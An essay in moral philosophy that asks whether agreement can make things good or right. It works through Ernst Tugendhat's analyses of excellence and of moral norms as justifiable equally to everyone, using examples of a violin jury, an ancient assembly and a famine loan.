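# Whether agreement can make something right, and why everyone should have a voice in it

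## What it means to say that agreement makes something right

Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, makes moral judgements true. Moral realists hold that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone thinks or would agree to. Others hold that only agreement between people makes something good or right. They may mean agreement among those competent to judge, as trained musicians are competent to judge music, or agreement among everyone a decision concerns.

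The German philosopher Ernst Tugendhat (1930–2023) worked out versions of both views. In *Vorlesungen über Ethik* ("Lectures on Ethics"), Tugendhat (1993) asked how people should understand morality once religion and tradition no longer justify it, and he rejected Immanuel Kant's attempt to give it an absolute foundation in reason. His motive was practical. In *Három előadás az etika problémáiról*, the Hungarian translation of three lectures from 1984, Tugendhat (2017) explained that morality consists of demands people make on one another's freedom, and that where they no longer share moral convictions, the only alternative to justifying those demands is force.

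### A jury and an assembly

Suppose a jury of nine experienced violinists hears six finalists in a competition, and all nine name the same player as the best. Now suppose the citizens' assembly of an ancient city votes on whether a creditor may enslave a debtor who cannot pay. Every citizen votes yes, including those who owe money, but the city's slaves have no vote.

The jury's verdict makes the player the winner, and the assembly's vote makes the enslavement of debtors lawful. In *Key Concepts in Philosophy*, Ferber (2015) calls facts of this kind institutional, a term he takes from the American philosopher John Searle. They exist because a community follows a rule that one thing counts as another. For example, saying certain words in front of an official counts as getting married, and scoring more runs than the other team counts as winning.

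Agreement can create winners and laws, but it is disputed whether it can also make the winner the best player or make enslavement right. In practice, an act can be lawful and still wrong. In Ferber's example, the people who carried out Hitler's secret directive authorising the murder of mentally handicapped and sick people did not break the law of the time, but what they did was still immoral.

### Evidence, criterion and ground

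Someone who says that a jury's agreement shows that a contestant is the best may only mean that the agreement is evidence that she is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objectivity* gives the usual reason for treating agreement as evidence. There are countless ways to misjudge something, so two people who both get it wrong will probably give different answers. If they give the same answer, that is a sign that they got it right.

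Suppose, for example, that each juror has a 60 per cent chance of picking the best of the six finalists and an 8 per cent chance of picking each of the other five, and that the jurors judge independently. Two jurors will both pick the best player 36 per cent of the time and the same wrong player about 3 per cent of the time. So when two jurors agree, they are right about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a single juror.

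This calculation gives much weaker support to the assembly's agreement. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so when two voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time agree, they are right about 69 times in 100. More voters would raise that figure quickly if they judged independently. But the citizens grew up under the same customs, and the creditors among them stand to gain from the law, so their unanimity may be evidence only of those customs and interests. The calculation also assumes that there is a right answer for the voters to find or miss.

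A person who treats agreement as the criterion goes further than one who treats it as evidence. A criterion is the test by which we tell whether something is good or right, and its result settles the matter. If a critic in the hall heard wrong notes, someone who regards the jury's agreement as evidence has a reason to doubt the verdict, but someone who regards it as the test has no reason to reopen the question.

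Ferber accepts agreement as evidence of truth in general, but not as the test for it. He thinks people come to agree on a proposition because it is true, which makes agreement a consequence of truth. He points to Robert Mayer, who discovered the conservation of energy and whose contemporaries did not accept it, and to the innocent defendant whom a court convicts, who may be the only one who clearly knows that he is innocent. However many people agree, we can always ask whether what they agree on is true. "Consequence" is perhaps a little strong, since Mayer's law was true without producing any agreement at the time, but Ferber's point still holds if people merely tend to agree eventually on what is true. He calls consensus a prima facie criterion, one that other considerations can overrule, which amounts to calling it evidence.

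The ground of something's being right is what makes it right, whether or not anyone can tell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond, which would still consist of carbon if everybody believed otherwise. Its price, say $1,000, does depend on us, because the diamond would be worth more if we all thought it was. To say in the full sense that agreement makes something right is to say that agreement is the ground of its rightness, as it is of the diamond's price.

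A criterion for judging whether something is so need not be the ground that makes it so. We use a thermometer to settle how warm bathwater is, but the reading doesn't warm the water. Similarly, a violin teacher can accept the jury's agreement as settling who played best and still hold that its intonation, rhythm and phrasing made the playing best.

Agreement could make a rule right without giving us a usable test of whether it is right. Someone might hold that a rule is right because everyone would accept it under perfect conditions, and admit that no one can find out whether they would. This distinction matters for judging objections, because many of them apply to only one of the claims. For example, a proof that agreement is an unreliable test of what is right would not settle whether agreement is what makes it right.

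### Whose agreement, and under what conditions

An actual agreement is one that people have in fact reached, like the assembly's vote, even if their reasons were poor. A debtor might have voted yes because his creditor was watching, or because he felt sure he would never fall behind on his payments. An idealised agreement is one that people would reach under specified better conditions, such as full information and no coercion. In the version Ferber takes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, everyone has an equal chance to speak and argue, nobody can pressure others into agreeing, and personal prestige counts for nothing. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce looked instead to the opinion on which all researchers will eventually agree.

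A defender of idealised agreement can reply that debtors who were free and well informed would hardly have voted for their own enslavement, so the assembly's vote was never the kind of agreement that makes things right. This is a good reply, but it means that the citizens' real unanimity no longer settles anything and that the argument now rests on a vote that never took place. Ferber doubts that anyone could tell when the idealised conditions hold, since power and the habit of deferring to authority can influence people without anyone noticing. His doubt seriously damages idealised agreement as a criterion of what is right, but does much less damage to it as a ground.

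A consensus is the agreement of all members of a stated group, so a majority is not a consensus. The two are easy to confuse. In a passage that Ferber quotes, Aristotle counted opinions as generally accepted if everyone, most people, or the experts accept them, and those can be three very different sets of opinions. Suppose the jury had split seven to two. The rules of the competition would still have produced a winner, but if being the best player consisted in the jury's consensus, none of the six would have been the best. Someone could say instead that the majority's preference makes a player the best, but they would then have to explain why being outnumbered makes the two dissenters wrong about the violin.

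The words "of a stated group" also matter. Few people mind that the audience has no vote on the jury, because the jurors' training and experience make them competent judges in this field. But many people would mind a good deal that the city's slaves have no vote in the assembly. A common complaint about their exclusion rests on the fairness premise, the assumption that everyone should have a voice in determining values.

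People outside the group also react to what it agrees on. Naves de Brito (2008), in *The Role of Reasons and Sentiments in Tugendhat's Moral Philosophy*, observes that people feel shame only within a moral system they share, but can feel indignation at what happens in one they reject. Someone who rejects the mullahs' rules for women feels no shame at breaking them, yet the way those rules treat women can make him angry. A traveller who heard about the assembly's vote might be indignant in the same way. Telling him that the citizens were unanimous would not answer his objection, because he objects to what they agreed on.

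### Good and right

The jury judges that something is good, while the assembly judges that something is right, or at least permissible. Ferber similarly says that we call people and their qualities good or bad, and actions right or wrong. He also separates values from norms. For example, the norm that one must not kill rests on the value of human life.

An agreement may be sufficient in the violinist's case and insufficient in the debtor's. Tugendhat, who analyses "good" in most of its uses as what there are reasons to prefer, draws a contrast between games and laws that fits both cases well. Asking for a justification of the rules of chess makes no sense, because anyone who dislikes them can decline to play. Laws and customs bind people whether they like it or not, and other people punish those who break them, so a person subject to them can fairly ask what justifies the restriction. A violinist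 who distrusts the jury can stay at home, but the debtor has no such choice, so "the assembly agreed" is a weak answer if he asks why he should submit.

### Subjective, intersubjective and objective validity

"I enjoyed the second finalist most" is subjective because it is valid only for the speaker. *Objectivity and Intersubjectivity in Moral Philosophy* (Julian, 2017) calls a fact objective if it obtains independently of the thoughts or reactions of subjects, as does the fact that a string is vibrating 440 times a second. Who won the competition falls into a third category, the intersubjective. It holds between people because they share certain rules and apply them.

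A person can be wrong about an intersubjective fact, so it is not a matter of personal opinion. A buyer who thinks the $1,000 diamond is worthless is mistaken about its price, and can learn the price by looking it up. Ferber makes the same point about the ban on killing, which exists whether or not any one person recognises it, but depends on the community that speaks and enforces it. Intersubjective facts differ from objective ones in that it is hard to see how we could all be wrong about the price, whereas we could all be wrong about the carbon.

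This is why slavery is an awkward case for anyone who thinks morality rests on agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), we think that what is wrong with slavery is more than a matter of taste, preference or common social practice, and that our moral disapproval can be misguided. A realist would say that the assembly was mistaken, and that Aristotle was too when he believed that some people are slaves by nature.

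This is a harder problem for philosophers who take morality to be intersubjective, such as Ferber. He holds that basic moral facts are institutional and that communities make them, and he concedes that people brought up three hundred years ago might have felt indifferent to the murder of someone from another tribe. But he also asks which institutional facts are morally good, and begins his answer with their benefits and harms, so he too needs something besides the community's agreement in order to criticise what the community has agreed on. Julian, who argues that people create morality's authority together by holding one another to account, says that one of the most pressing challenges for his view is to make sense of how morality is not contingent. The citizens in the assembly could have voted the other way, and it is hard to believe that the wrong done to the debtor depended on how they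 voted.

Realists must also explain how a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's desires, practices or institutions could place a demand on people at all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this is far easier to explain for those who think that we create the demands ourselves. Realism also seems less natural in the case of the jury than in the case of the assembly. If every trained listener preferred the violinist's playing, after as many hearings as they liked and with nothing to gain from the result, it is not obvious what could still make her only the second-best violinist in the hall.

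## The good as what experts agree in preferring

Tugendhat's view of what makes a violinist good is part of his analysis of the word "good", which he kept returning to from the 1970s to the 2000s. In the first of the 1984 lectures, he says he thinks "better" has priority over "good", and he compares "good" with "long" and "warm". We arrange planks by length, and a plank is long if it comes fairly high in the order. Similarly, we arrange things on a scale of preference. One thing is better than another if it stands higher on that scale, and good if it stands fairly high or at least above the average.

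Some preferences are only personal likings. "I like this knife" mentions the person who prefers it, but "this knife is better" doesn't, as if the preference belonged to the knife. Tugendhat calls a preference objective when we don't feel that we are deciding it. It seems to us that the thing itself requires us to prefer it, so we claim that everyone should. We can usually give reasons for this claim, which leads him to take "what there are reasons to prefer" as the core meaning of "good". A person choosing a knife would be unreasonable not to take the better one.

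He adds that the reasons never settle everything and that what remains is subjective, though he admits that he is only asserting this. The claim is plausible, since two cooks can agree that one knife stays sharp for longer and the other is lighter, and still disagree about which is better.

The definition ties goodness to what people want. Leyrer (2012), in *Ernst Tugendhat und die intellektuelle Redlichkeit*, a study of Tugendhat's idea of intellectual honesty, quotes a warning from his *Egozentrizität und Mystik* ("Egocentricity and Mysticism", 2003) against treating the good as something that exists independently of any will. Leyrer stresses that he means wanting on reflection, for reasons, and not mere whim. She is less sure about the comparison with "long" and "warm", and her doubt has some support, since planks would differ in length even if nobody cared which was longer, but a scale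 of preference needs someone who prefers.

### Watches and violinists

Our reasons for choosing one watch over another come from their function. A watch that loses two seconds a day is better than one that loses two minutes, and anyone who knows what watches are for can use an accurate clock to check which is better. Watchmakers might see it sooner, but their agreement would only be evidence of something the rest of us could find out without them.

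In 1984 Tugendhat put footballers in the same group as knives, since both are good to the extent that they are suited to what they characteristically do. He put wine and music in a separate, aesthetic group, which he treated as an exception to the core meaning of "good". We feel that one piece of music is better than another, but we seem unable to justify the preference, which brings the judgement close to mere liking. He set this difficulty aside and referred readers to his earlier book *Selbstbewußtsein und Selbstbestimmung* ("Self-Consciousness and Self-Determination", 1979).

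A violinist is hard to place in this scheme. Her playing is a learned skill that she can improve, like a footballer's passing. But unlike a good pass, which helps a team to win, good violin playing helps to produce good music, which was the exception.

In the *Lectures on Ethics*, where the good violinist is one of his examples, Tugendhat drew on *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963) by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. In a passage that Leyrer quotes, Tugendhat credits von Wright with separating two kinds of goodness that the Aristotelian tradition had mostly not distinguished, calling both excellence. A watch has instrumental goodness because it is fit for a purpose. A musician or a skier has technical goodness, from the Greek *techne*, meaning an art or skill. Von Wright explains technical goodness as being good *at* something, and his examples include chess players, runners,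 carpenters, generals and singers. Some skilled activities also serve a purpose. We want soldiers to defend us and teachers to teach us, and we judge them partly by whether they do. Von Wright finds no such essential connection with a purpose in chess or athletics, so he calls being good at them pure technical goodness.

Tugendhat kept the idea but changed its name. By 2003 he was calling this kind of goodness adverbial, because it concerns how *well* someone dances, calculates or plays. He also explained where it comes from. He thinks that other animals learn to do an activity in the way a situation calls for, while human beings can detach the activity from the situation and learn to do it better. They therefore have a scale from worse to better to excellent, with no upper end, instead of a single right response. He was struck by how much of what people do for its own sake consists in doing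 something well, and by how much pleasure they take in watching others do it well. This helps to explain why excellence in playing the violin matters to us even though the playing serves no function.

Tugendhat refers to the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch for the open-ended scale, since she wrote of "degrees of excellence" in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). But he did not get the scale from her. Leyrer finds the expression "scale of excellence" already in Tugendhat's 1979 book, and points out that in the *Lectures on Ethics* Tugendhat calls J. O. Urmson's essay *On Grading* (1950) the classic treatment. He seems to have taken from Murdoch the idea that we could do better even at what we do well, and that to improve we have to work against our own laziness and self-importance.

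Murdoch's picture of that effort fits badly with the idea that experts make a performance good by agreeing in preferring it. She holds that artists improve by paying attention to what is really there, and that personal fantasy is the chief enemy of excellence in both art and morality. She cites the poet Rilke's remark that Cézanne did not paint "I like it" but "There it is". If excellence in painting involves this kind of attention, the painter has something to get right, and every critic could miss it. Tugendhat adopted Murdoch's degrees of excellence while still holding that nothing is good independently of any will, and it is not obvious that these views are compatible.

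### How much he leaves to the experts

Tugendhat's analysis suggests an argument by elimination about what makes one violinist better than another. Someone who says that the second finalist is the better player claims that there are reasons for everyone to prefer her. A function would supply such reasons, but playing the violin has no function that could serve as a measure. Mere liking can't supply them either, because it holds only for the person who has it. That leaves the ranking by people trained in the activity. If the argument is right, being the better violinist means being the one whom trained people agree in preferring.

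This strong account treats expert consensus as the only criterion of excellence and, in its boldest form, also as what makes something excellent. It is related to David Hume's and John Stuart Mill's appeals to competent judges. It is a reconstruction, because it claims more than Tugendhat says about "good" and excellence in the lectures of 1984 and 1993 and the book of 2003.

Tugendhat analysed the word "good" in 1984 without appealing to experts. In the *Lectures on Ethics* he says that a competition establishes the excellence of a skier or musician. His verb is *feststellen*, which normally means to find out, and people can only find out what is already the case. The verb therefore fits better with the view that the competition is a criterion of excellence, or just evidence of it, than with the view that it is the ground of excellence.

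In *Egocentricity and Mysticism*, as quoted by Leyrer, Tugendhat says that such rankings can rest on various reasons but always involve an intersubjective claim, and that other people esteem a performance according to the level it reaches. Saying that others should agree with a claim is much weaker than saying that their agreement makes it true. Someone who says that the earth is round also expects others to agree. Tugendhat admits in the same book that he has no satisfactory theory of this use of "good". In a later reply to the philosopher Stefan Gosepath, he distinguished only between what is good for oneself and what is morally good, and did not mention excellence.

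Tugendhat comes closest to the strong account in a passage from the *Lectures on Ethics* that Korelc (2001), in *Papel da razão e do sentimento na proposta ética de Tugendhat*, quotes in full. He writes that once no higher authority lays down what is good, intersubjectivity seems to be the only remaining sense of objective preference. This is the same kind of argument by elimination, but here he is discussing moral goodness. He has in mind all the members of the moral community, with their wishes and interests, and gives experts no special position among them.

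Another part of *Egocentricity and Mysticism* gives a reason to doubt the strong account. Tugendhat discusses people who are intellectually honest in a broad sense, and mentions Cézanne. They ask for themselves what is good in their own field and resist the temptation of applause. They aim at what is really good in the activity, not what only seems good. If being good consisted in being preferred by experts, a painter who wanted to be really good would be aiming at their approval. A defender of the strong account could answer that applause comes from the public, and that a painter may despise it while respecting the judgement of other painters. That answer works for a painter who refuses to please the crowd, but not for one whom the leading painters of the day reject and who carries on because he thinks they are wrong.

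The argument by elimination also overlooks a possibility. An activity with no function may still have an aim fixed by its rules, so the experts' preference need not be the only standard left. Tugendhat mentions skiers and musicians together, but a clock decides a downhill race, while a jury decides a violin competition. If every coach agrees that the woman who came second skied better, they may be right about her style, but she was still slower. Chess players can likewise show how good they are by winning, whichever moves the experts prefer.

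Even in a violin competition, a machine could measure some of what matters, such as whether the notes are in tune. No machine can measure how much a slightly flat top note should count against a beautifully shaped phrase, and the strong account is most plausible for questions like this, about how to weigh one quality against another. But jurors give reasons for these judgments too. A juror who thinks a phrase was shapeless will talk about the phrase, and it would be strange if she said only that her colleagues disliked it.

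A defender of the strong account can accept this and say that well-shaped phrasing is a merit only because trained listeners agree in preferring it. Jurors would then give reasons in the ordinary way, and the consensus would explain why those are reasons. This is the best form of the view, because it doesn't require anyone to confuse judging the violinist with counting votes. It also makes a great deal depend on trained listeners continuing to prefer the same things.

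### When a new style reverses the ranking

Suppose that in 1955 five experienced violinists listen to recordings of three performances of the same Bach partita. The first player takes slow tempos, with a broad tone and constant vibrato. The third plays quickly and lightly, almost without vibrato, so that the dance movements sound like dances. The second is in between. All five judges rank the first performance highest and the third lowest. Forty years later, when the light style has become the usual one, five other violinists hear the same recordings and all rank them in the opposite order.

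If excellence consists in the actual agreement of experts at the time, neither panel made a mistake. The first performance was the best of the three in 1955 and the worst in 1995, although the recording had not changed. A diamond's price can change in the same way, but someone who paid $1,000 for the stone in 1955 doesn't contradict someone who offers $500 for it in 1995, whereas the two panels do seem to contradict each other. The later judges might say that the earlier ones mistook heaviness for depth, but on this version of the strong account they could never be right about that.

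The third player has more reason to complain. If he insisted in 1955 that his way of playing Bach was better, he was wrong by definition. He then became right at some point in the following decades, even if he had stopped playing by then.

Combining the panels doesn't help. For any two of the performances, five of the ten judges prefer one and five prefer the other, so the combined group has neither a consensus nor a majority.

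Perhaps both panels were right, each for its own members. Kölbel (2016), in *Aesthetic Judge-Dependence and Expertise*, defends the view that whether a judge is correct to apply an aesthetic concept to something can depend on personal features of that judge. If we treat "better performance" as such a concept, the judges of 1955 may have been correct to call the first performance the best, and the judges of 1995 correct to call it the worst, because training had given them different sensibilities. This could be so even if the recording had not changed. Kölbel also tries to explain how there can still seem to be experts on some aesthetic questions. For Tugendhat, however, this solution would have a serious drawback. He holds that "better" differs from "I like it" because it makes a claim on everyone, and a ranking that is correct only for judges with a certain sensibility can't justify that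 claim.

A defender of the strong account could instead appeal to idealised agreement, meaning what the judges of 1955 would have preferred had they known the newer style as well as their own. Suppose they had never heard Bach played with a light bow and mistook the short notes for a weak tone. After some months with the new style, they can follow the separate voices and feel the pulse of the dance, and they realise this is what they had always wanted from Bach. All five now prefer the third recording. Their first ranking was then mistaken, and they can recognise this by a standard they already held.

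Suppose instead that the earlier judges come to hear everything their successors hear and still prefer the first recording, because they think Bach should sound grand. Then it is hard to find a mistake in their judgment. A style with different aims has replaced theirs. We can say which performance is grander and which is more dance-like, but expert agreement doesn't settle which is better overall. In a real change of style, the earlier judges would probably have misheard some things, and their successors would also have wanted something different from the music.

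Idealised agreement therefore lets the strong account distinguish a mistaken ranking from a superseded one. But the account still needs further reasons. A violinist who spends ten years among players of the light style may come to prefer it because she hears more in the music, or simply because she has got used to it. To find out which, we would have to ask what she now hears that she missed before, and whether it is really there in the playing. If only her final preference counted, it would make no difference which explanation was true.

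Expert consensus works well as a criterion of excellence while a style is settled, because the experts then largely agree on what to listen for. It works badly as the sole ground of excellence, because we couldn't then explain why it matters how the experts came to agree.

### Moral goodness as a special case of excellence

In 1984 Tugendhat did not think that an account of good knives and good footballers would lead to morality. In its core meaning, "good" applies to what it would be unreasonable not to prefer, and he denied that people who act immorally are necessarily unreasonable. A man who cheats his business partner and gets away with it may be serving his own interests rationally. Tugendhat declared that his attempt to explain morality through value judgements had failed, and he turned to social norms instead. In a footnote he mentions another possibility, which he associates with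 Aristotle, that a morally good action might be one that a good human being would do. But he doubted that we could understand "good human being" on the model of "good knife", since that would mean giving human beings a function.

Tugendhat later took up a version of this idea without the function. According to Korelc, the *Lectures on Ethics* make the concept of a good human being the standard by which we judge actions morally. Being good in this sense is a central ability that people need in order to live together, rather than a special one like a technical or artistic ability. Tugendhat describes it as being someone others can deal and cooperate with. In *Egocentricity and Mysticism* he went further and wrote that moral goodness is a special case of adverbial goodness, and so of excellence. Von Wright, from whom he had taken the idea of technical goodness, also denied that moral goodness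 is one of the basic forms of goodness, but derived it from what is beneficial.

Leyrer finds the common element in how other people respond. They rate a violinist's playing and a person's conduct, and the person rated cares about the result. A violinist who plays well gets applause and feels proud. One who plays badly may feel ashamed even if nobody was listening, because she can imagine what others would have thought. When someone acts wrongly, the feelings are more serious. Other people are indignant, and the wrongdoer feels guilt as well as shame.

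Tugendhat names two differences between moral goodness and other kinds of excellence. Moral demands are unconditional, whereas the demands on a violinist apply only if she wants to play the violin. If she gives it up, nobody can blame her for playing out of tune. Being a decent person isn't optional in the same way. Leyrer notes that someone could reject every moral community, but that this would be a radical step.

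Moral demands are also mutual, unlike musical ones. A retired juror who can't play because of arthritis can still fairly criticise a soloist's intonation. But if he demands that she keep her promises, she can demand the same of him.

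## The morally right as what can be justified equally to everyone

In *Como devemos entender a moral* ("How we should understand morality"), Tugendhat (2001) defines a morality as a lifelong system of mutual demands. Each person makes the demands and has to meet them, as the retired juror and the soloist do with promises.

Every such system includes an idea of a good person. Tugendhat adapted his account of this idea from section 66 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where the American philosopher John Rawls describes a good person as someone with more than the average share of the moral qualities that it is rational for people to want in one another. The people Rawls has in mind are in what he calls the original position, an imagined situation in which they choose principles for their society without knowing who they will be in it. Tugendhat kept the idea that people want something in one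 another but dropped the imagined choice. In his version, a good person is what the members of her moral community want, or demand, one another to be. He deliberately makes this definition fit communities that prize revenge as well as those that prize forgiveness, because he starts from the way anthropologists use the word "morality" and leaves open which moralities are justified.

Tugendhat distinguishes kinds of "ought" by asking what happens when someone doesn't comply. If you ignore the advice that you ought to take an umbrella, you get wet. If you break a moral norm, people are indignant, and he describes their indignation as a tendency to excommunicate. *Las penúltimas razones de la moralidad en Tugendhat* (Bonet-Sánchez, 2017), a survey of his attempts to justify morality, traces this part of the theory to the English philosopher Peter Strawson. Suppose one man humiliates another in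 front of a bystander. The victim feels resentment, the bystander feels indignation, and the offender, once he stops making excuses, feels guilt, which Tugendhat calls internalised indignation. Someone who accepts a norm is indignant when others break it, so she can hardly excuse herself when she breaks it too.

Tugendhat argues that this does not reduce morality to conformity, because people consider their norms justified and can be mistaken about that. A moral reformer such as Jesus tried to show his contemporaries that they were feeling indignation and guilt about the wrong acts, not that they should give up these feelings.

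Schälike (2009), in *Moral und Interesse*, raises a different objection about the feelings. In the *Lectures on Ethics*, Tugendhat explains the moral "must" by the inner penalty for not complying. Schälike replies that we feel ashamed because we have fallen short of a standard we care about, so it is odd to say that we care about the standard in order to avoid the shame. He seems to be right about our motives, but this doesn't affect Tugendhat's account of which norms are right. The citizens of the ancient city may be sincerely indignant at a debtor who runs away, but they would still have to justify the demand that he stay and be enslaved.

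### Why to everyone, and why equally

Tugendhat regards moral norms as general imperatives that people address to one another. He thinks a norm, like the imperative "Close the door", is neither true nor false, so nobody can prove it. He uses "justifying a norm" to mean showing the person it is addressed to that they have a reason to submit to it.

For much of history, people found that reason in an authority. A child asks why she mustn't lie, and her parents answer that we are God's children and God forbids it. She can ask whether lying is wrong because God forbids it, or whether God forbids it because it is wrong. In the first case, God looks like a tyrant. In the second, lying must be wrong for some reason that her parents could give without mentioning God.

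Once the child stops believing in the authority, Tugendhat says, her parents can appeal only to what she herself wants. They can ask whether she would prefer a world where nobody demanded anything of anyone. If she wants others to be obliged to tell her the truth, she can't expect them to accept that obligation unless she accepts it too. Tugendhat also rules out appeals to pure reason, a fixed human nature and our genes, because each would put something above the wills of the people concerned.

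So a norm must be justifiable to each person it binds. To show that it must also be justifiable to each *equally*, Tugendhat compares a morality with an ordinary contract. Suppose a creditor lends grain at 40 per cent interest during a famine, and the debtor accepts because his family would otherwise starve. The contract is good enough for each of them, and a contract needs nothing more. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier modelled morality on such bargains in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

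Tugendhat objects that the members of a moral community share an idea of what is good and must be able to defend it to one another. The creditor can't defend his terms to the debtor by saying that each of them found the deal acceptable, because the debtor will ask why the creditor's interests counted for more. According to Tugendhat, the only answer that ends this questioning is that everyone's interests counted equally. He concludes that "good" must mean equally good for everyone. This requires equal consideration, but he leaves open how far it also requires equal shares of material things. He adds that on Gauthier's model, it would be irrational to make concessions to the weak, and disabled people could be left out of the agreement.

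The assembly's vote doesn't show that its law meets this standard, and nobody has tried to justify the law to the slaves. Tugendhat considers a group that limits its moral agreement to its own members. They can't justify the exclusion to the people they exclude, and a member might well answer "So what?" But then other members could take the same attitude towards him, until only an ordinary contract remained. The group also has to use force to keep the outsiders subordinate, because they have no reason to accept its norms.

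In his 1993 lectures, Tugendhat holds that the morally good is "what can or could be accepted as good by everybody". This wording comes from the summary of *Universalistically approved intersubjective attitudes*, the English version of the fifteenth lecture. The phrase "can or could" means that a norm everyone had equal reason to accept would be right even if nobody had yet thought of it, and that a norm everyone had voted for might still be wrong. Tugendhat therefore grounds moral rightness in a kind of idealised agreement. He needs to know what reasons people have, but he doesn't need to speculate about how an imaginary vote would go.

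### What he changed

Bonet-Sánchez compares Tugendhat to Spanish families of the 1970s who redecorated cheaply by moving furniture from room to room and only occasionally buying a new piece. Tugendhat likewise kept changing the place of the phrase "equally for everyone" in his theory. In his 1984 book, it describes a property that justified norms must have. In 1993 it belongs to the concept of the good, and in *Dialog in Leticia* (1997) to the concept of justification.

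Tugendhat was already revising his view in the 1984 book. As *La pregunta más humana* (2014) points out, it combines the three lectures, from 1981, with "Retractations" from 1983. Bonet-Sánchez says that discussions with Tugendhat's student Ursula Wolf prompted the revisions. In them he explained the force of moral norms by the contempt that people who break them feel for themselves or expect from others. He adopted Strawson's set of feelings only around 1990.

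Tugendhat's *Lectures on Ethics* gave the most Kantian version of his moral theory. *La moral del respeto universal* (Dias 2018) explains that he took his concept of the good from Kant's command never to treat people merely as means. To respect someone is to recognise her as having rights. Tugendhat did not think he could derive this concept of the good from any higher principle, so he could only argue that it was more plausible than its rivals, such as utilitarianism.

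In the same lectures, Tugendhat drew on the Scottish economist and philosopher Adam Smith. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith asks us to judge our own conduct as an impartial spectator would, someone who can sympathise with us but has no stake in the matter. A creditor who is furious about an unpaid loan has to lower his anger until such a spectator could share it. The spectator is useful to Tugendhat because what someone who takes neither side approves is a fair guide to what everybody could approve. Smith also helps Tugendhat extend his account of what people owe one another to their attitudes, since a creditor who keeps every rule can still gloat over a ruined debtor.

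Smith also noticed that we want to avoid deserving blame as well as receiving it. Bonet-Sánchez thinks this is the decisive step in Tugendhat's account of why people act morally. If we only wanted to keep our neighbours' good opinion, a debtor who could forge a receipt undetected would have no reason not to. But a debtor who doesn't want to deserve their contempt has a reason not to forge it, even if nobody would find out.

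In *Dialog in Leticia*, a book in which he argues with himself, Tugendhat declared his Kantian approach a failure and went back to a view closer to contract theory. He had once thought that no contract could explain conscience, because people who agree to rules out of self-interest should be happy to break them in secret. By 2001 he called this a mistake, saying that people agree to a whole system of demands and can't take part in it without being prepared to feel indignation and guilt.

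By 2005, Tugendhat had added natural compassion to self-interest as a source of morality, according to *La teoría de Ernst Tugendhat sobre las fuentes de la moral* (Wolf, 2018). A contract based on self-interest can't explain why it is wrong to torture a dog, since dogs make no agreements and can't shame us for breaking them. But the contract covers those who can bind one another, while compassion extends to everything that can suffer. According to Wolf, Tugendhat saw this tension and seems finally to have moved universal benevolence out of morality and into what he called mysticism.

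Bonet-Sánchez finds the changes smaller than Tugendhat believed, because Tugendhat drew the same conclusions about equality and human rights each time. Those conclusions may be robust, since he could reach them through several arguments, or he may have been surer of equality than of any argument he found for it.

### "Take it or leave it"

Even a perfect justification of this kind would not force anyone to be moral. Habermas thought that a sceptic who enters an argument has already accepted the moral principle, but Tugendhat held that people can decline it without contradicting themselves. In his 1993 lectures, he wrote that a philosopher can only point out what is at stake in being moral, and then each person has to "take it or leave it". He added that life might be simpler, but also less serious, if morality were a part of us like the heart or the backbone. In his view, attempts to make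 the basis of morality look stronger than it is have never made people more inclined to be moral.

He did offer some encouragement. Most of us want love and friendship, and he argued that a balanced loving relationship is impossible without a moral attitude. Schälike answers that an unsentimental look at real life shows otherwise. A man can be honest with his wife and friends because he is fond of them and would hate to lose them, and still swindle strangers. Schälike's example of someone who sees himself above all as a member of a group raises a similar problem for the idea of the good human being. Such a person might respect only the group's members and be known among them as a very good man, as many slave owners must have been.

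Tugendhat also accepts that people can pretend to accept a morality. In a case Dias describes, someone joins the moral community for its benefits and breaks the rules whenever he can get away with it. He knows what others expect of him and feels no guilt. She concludes that he is only playing the part of a member and never had a reason to accept the morality. She may be right, but that doesn't help the people he cheats. Smith's point about deserving blame wouldn't sway him either, because it affects only people who already care what they deserve.

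Schälike draws the harsher conclusion that if moral demands hold only among people who have taken on the shared ideal, anyone who leaves it can't be accused of a moral fault. We may only pity him or call him stupid. In practice we also feel indignation at people outside our own community, as the traveller's reaction to the assembly's vote showed. But the feeling isn't enough for Tugendhat, who holds that we justify a demand by giving the other person a reason to accept it. If the swindler has no such reason, our indignation at him is unjustified by Tugendhat's own standard.

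### Equally strong reasons

One critic argued as early as 1993 that the theory had to fail because its two aims contradict each other. Tugendhat wanted a principle that doesn't reduce to individual interests, and he wanted to reach it without presupposing anything. In the famine loan, if only the two men's interests count, the creditor will hold out for the terms that suit him best, and the two will be treated equally only if the debtor happens to be just as strong. If the debtor is to count equally however weak he is, something other than their interests has to ensure it.

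Rosenthal (2006) pursues this point in "Der Primat der Gleichheit", a chapter in a volume on Tugendhat's ethics edited by Nico Scarano and Mauricio Suárez. He draws mainly on two 1997 texts in which Tugendhat explains equal justification. For Tugendhat, justifying a norm to someone means showing that it serves the ordinary interests she has before she accepts any morality. Justifying it equally to everyone means showing that they all have an equally strong motive to agree. Tugendhat requires equally strong motives because people with a weaker motive would be only partial members of the community, and to that extent others would be forcing them to take part.

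Rosenthal replies that very few rules could pass this test. A general ban on killing might, since nearly everyone has about the same interest in staying alive. People's interests in property differ more. A landowner with 200 hectares and a tenant with none both want some protection for what they own, if only to stop neighbours from taking their tools. But a community has to adopt specific rules, including how heavily to tax land and whether children may inherit it, and any set of rules will suit one of the two better than the other.

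Tugendhat thought that liberal morality largely reflects the interests of the propertied class and so isn't equally justifiable to everyone. As Rosenthal points out, a morality with more redistribution would only reverse the problem, because the wealthy would then have the weaker motive to accept it. Sharing things out by need or by achievement raises the same problem, because people usually have a fair idea whether they are among the needy or the able.

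Rosenthal also asks why the reasons have to be equally strong. If it is rational for the tenant to accept a set of rules, then those rules have been justified to her, and it shouldn't matter that the landowner has an even better reason to accept them. Someone who takes a flat because it is slightly better than the alternatives still accepts it fully. Since nobody ever gets exactly the rules he would like best, everyone's consent is a compromise, so if compromise is a kind of force, everyone is being forced.

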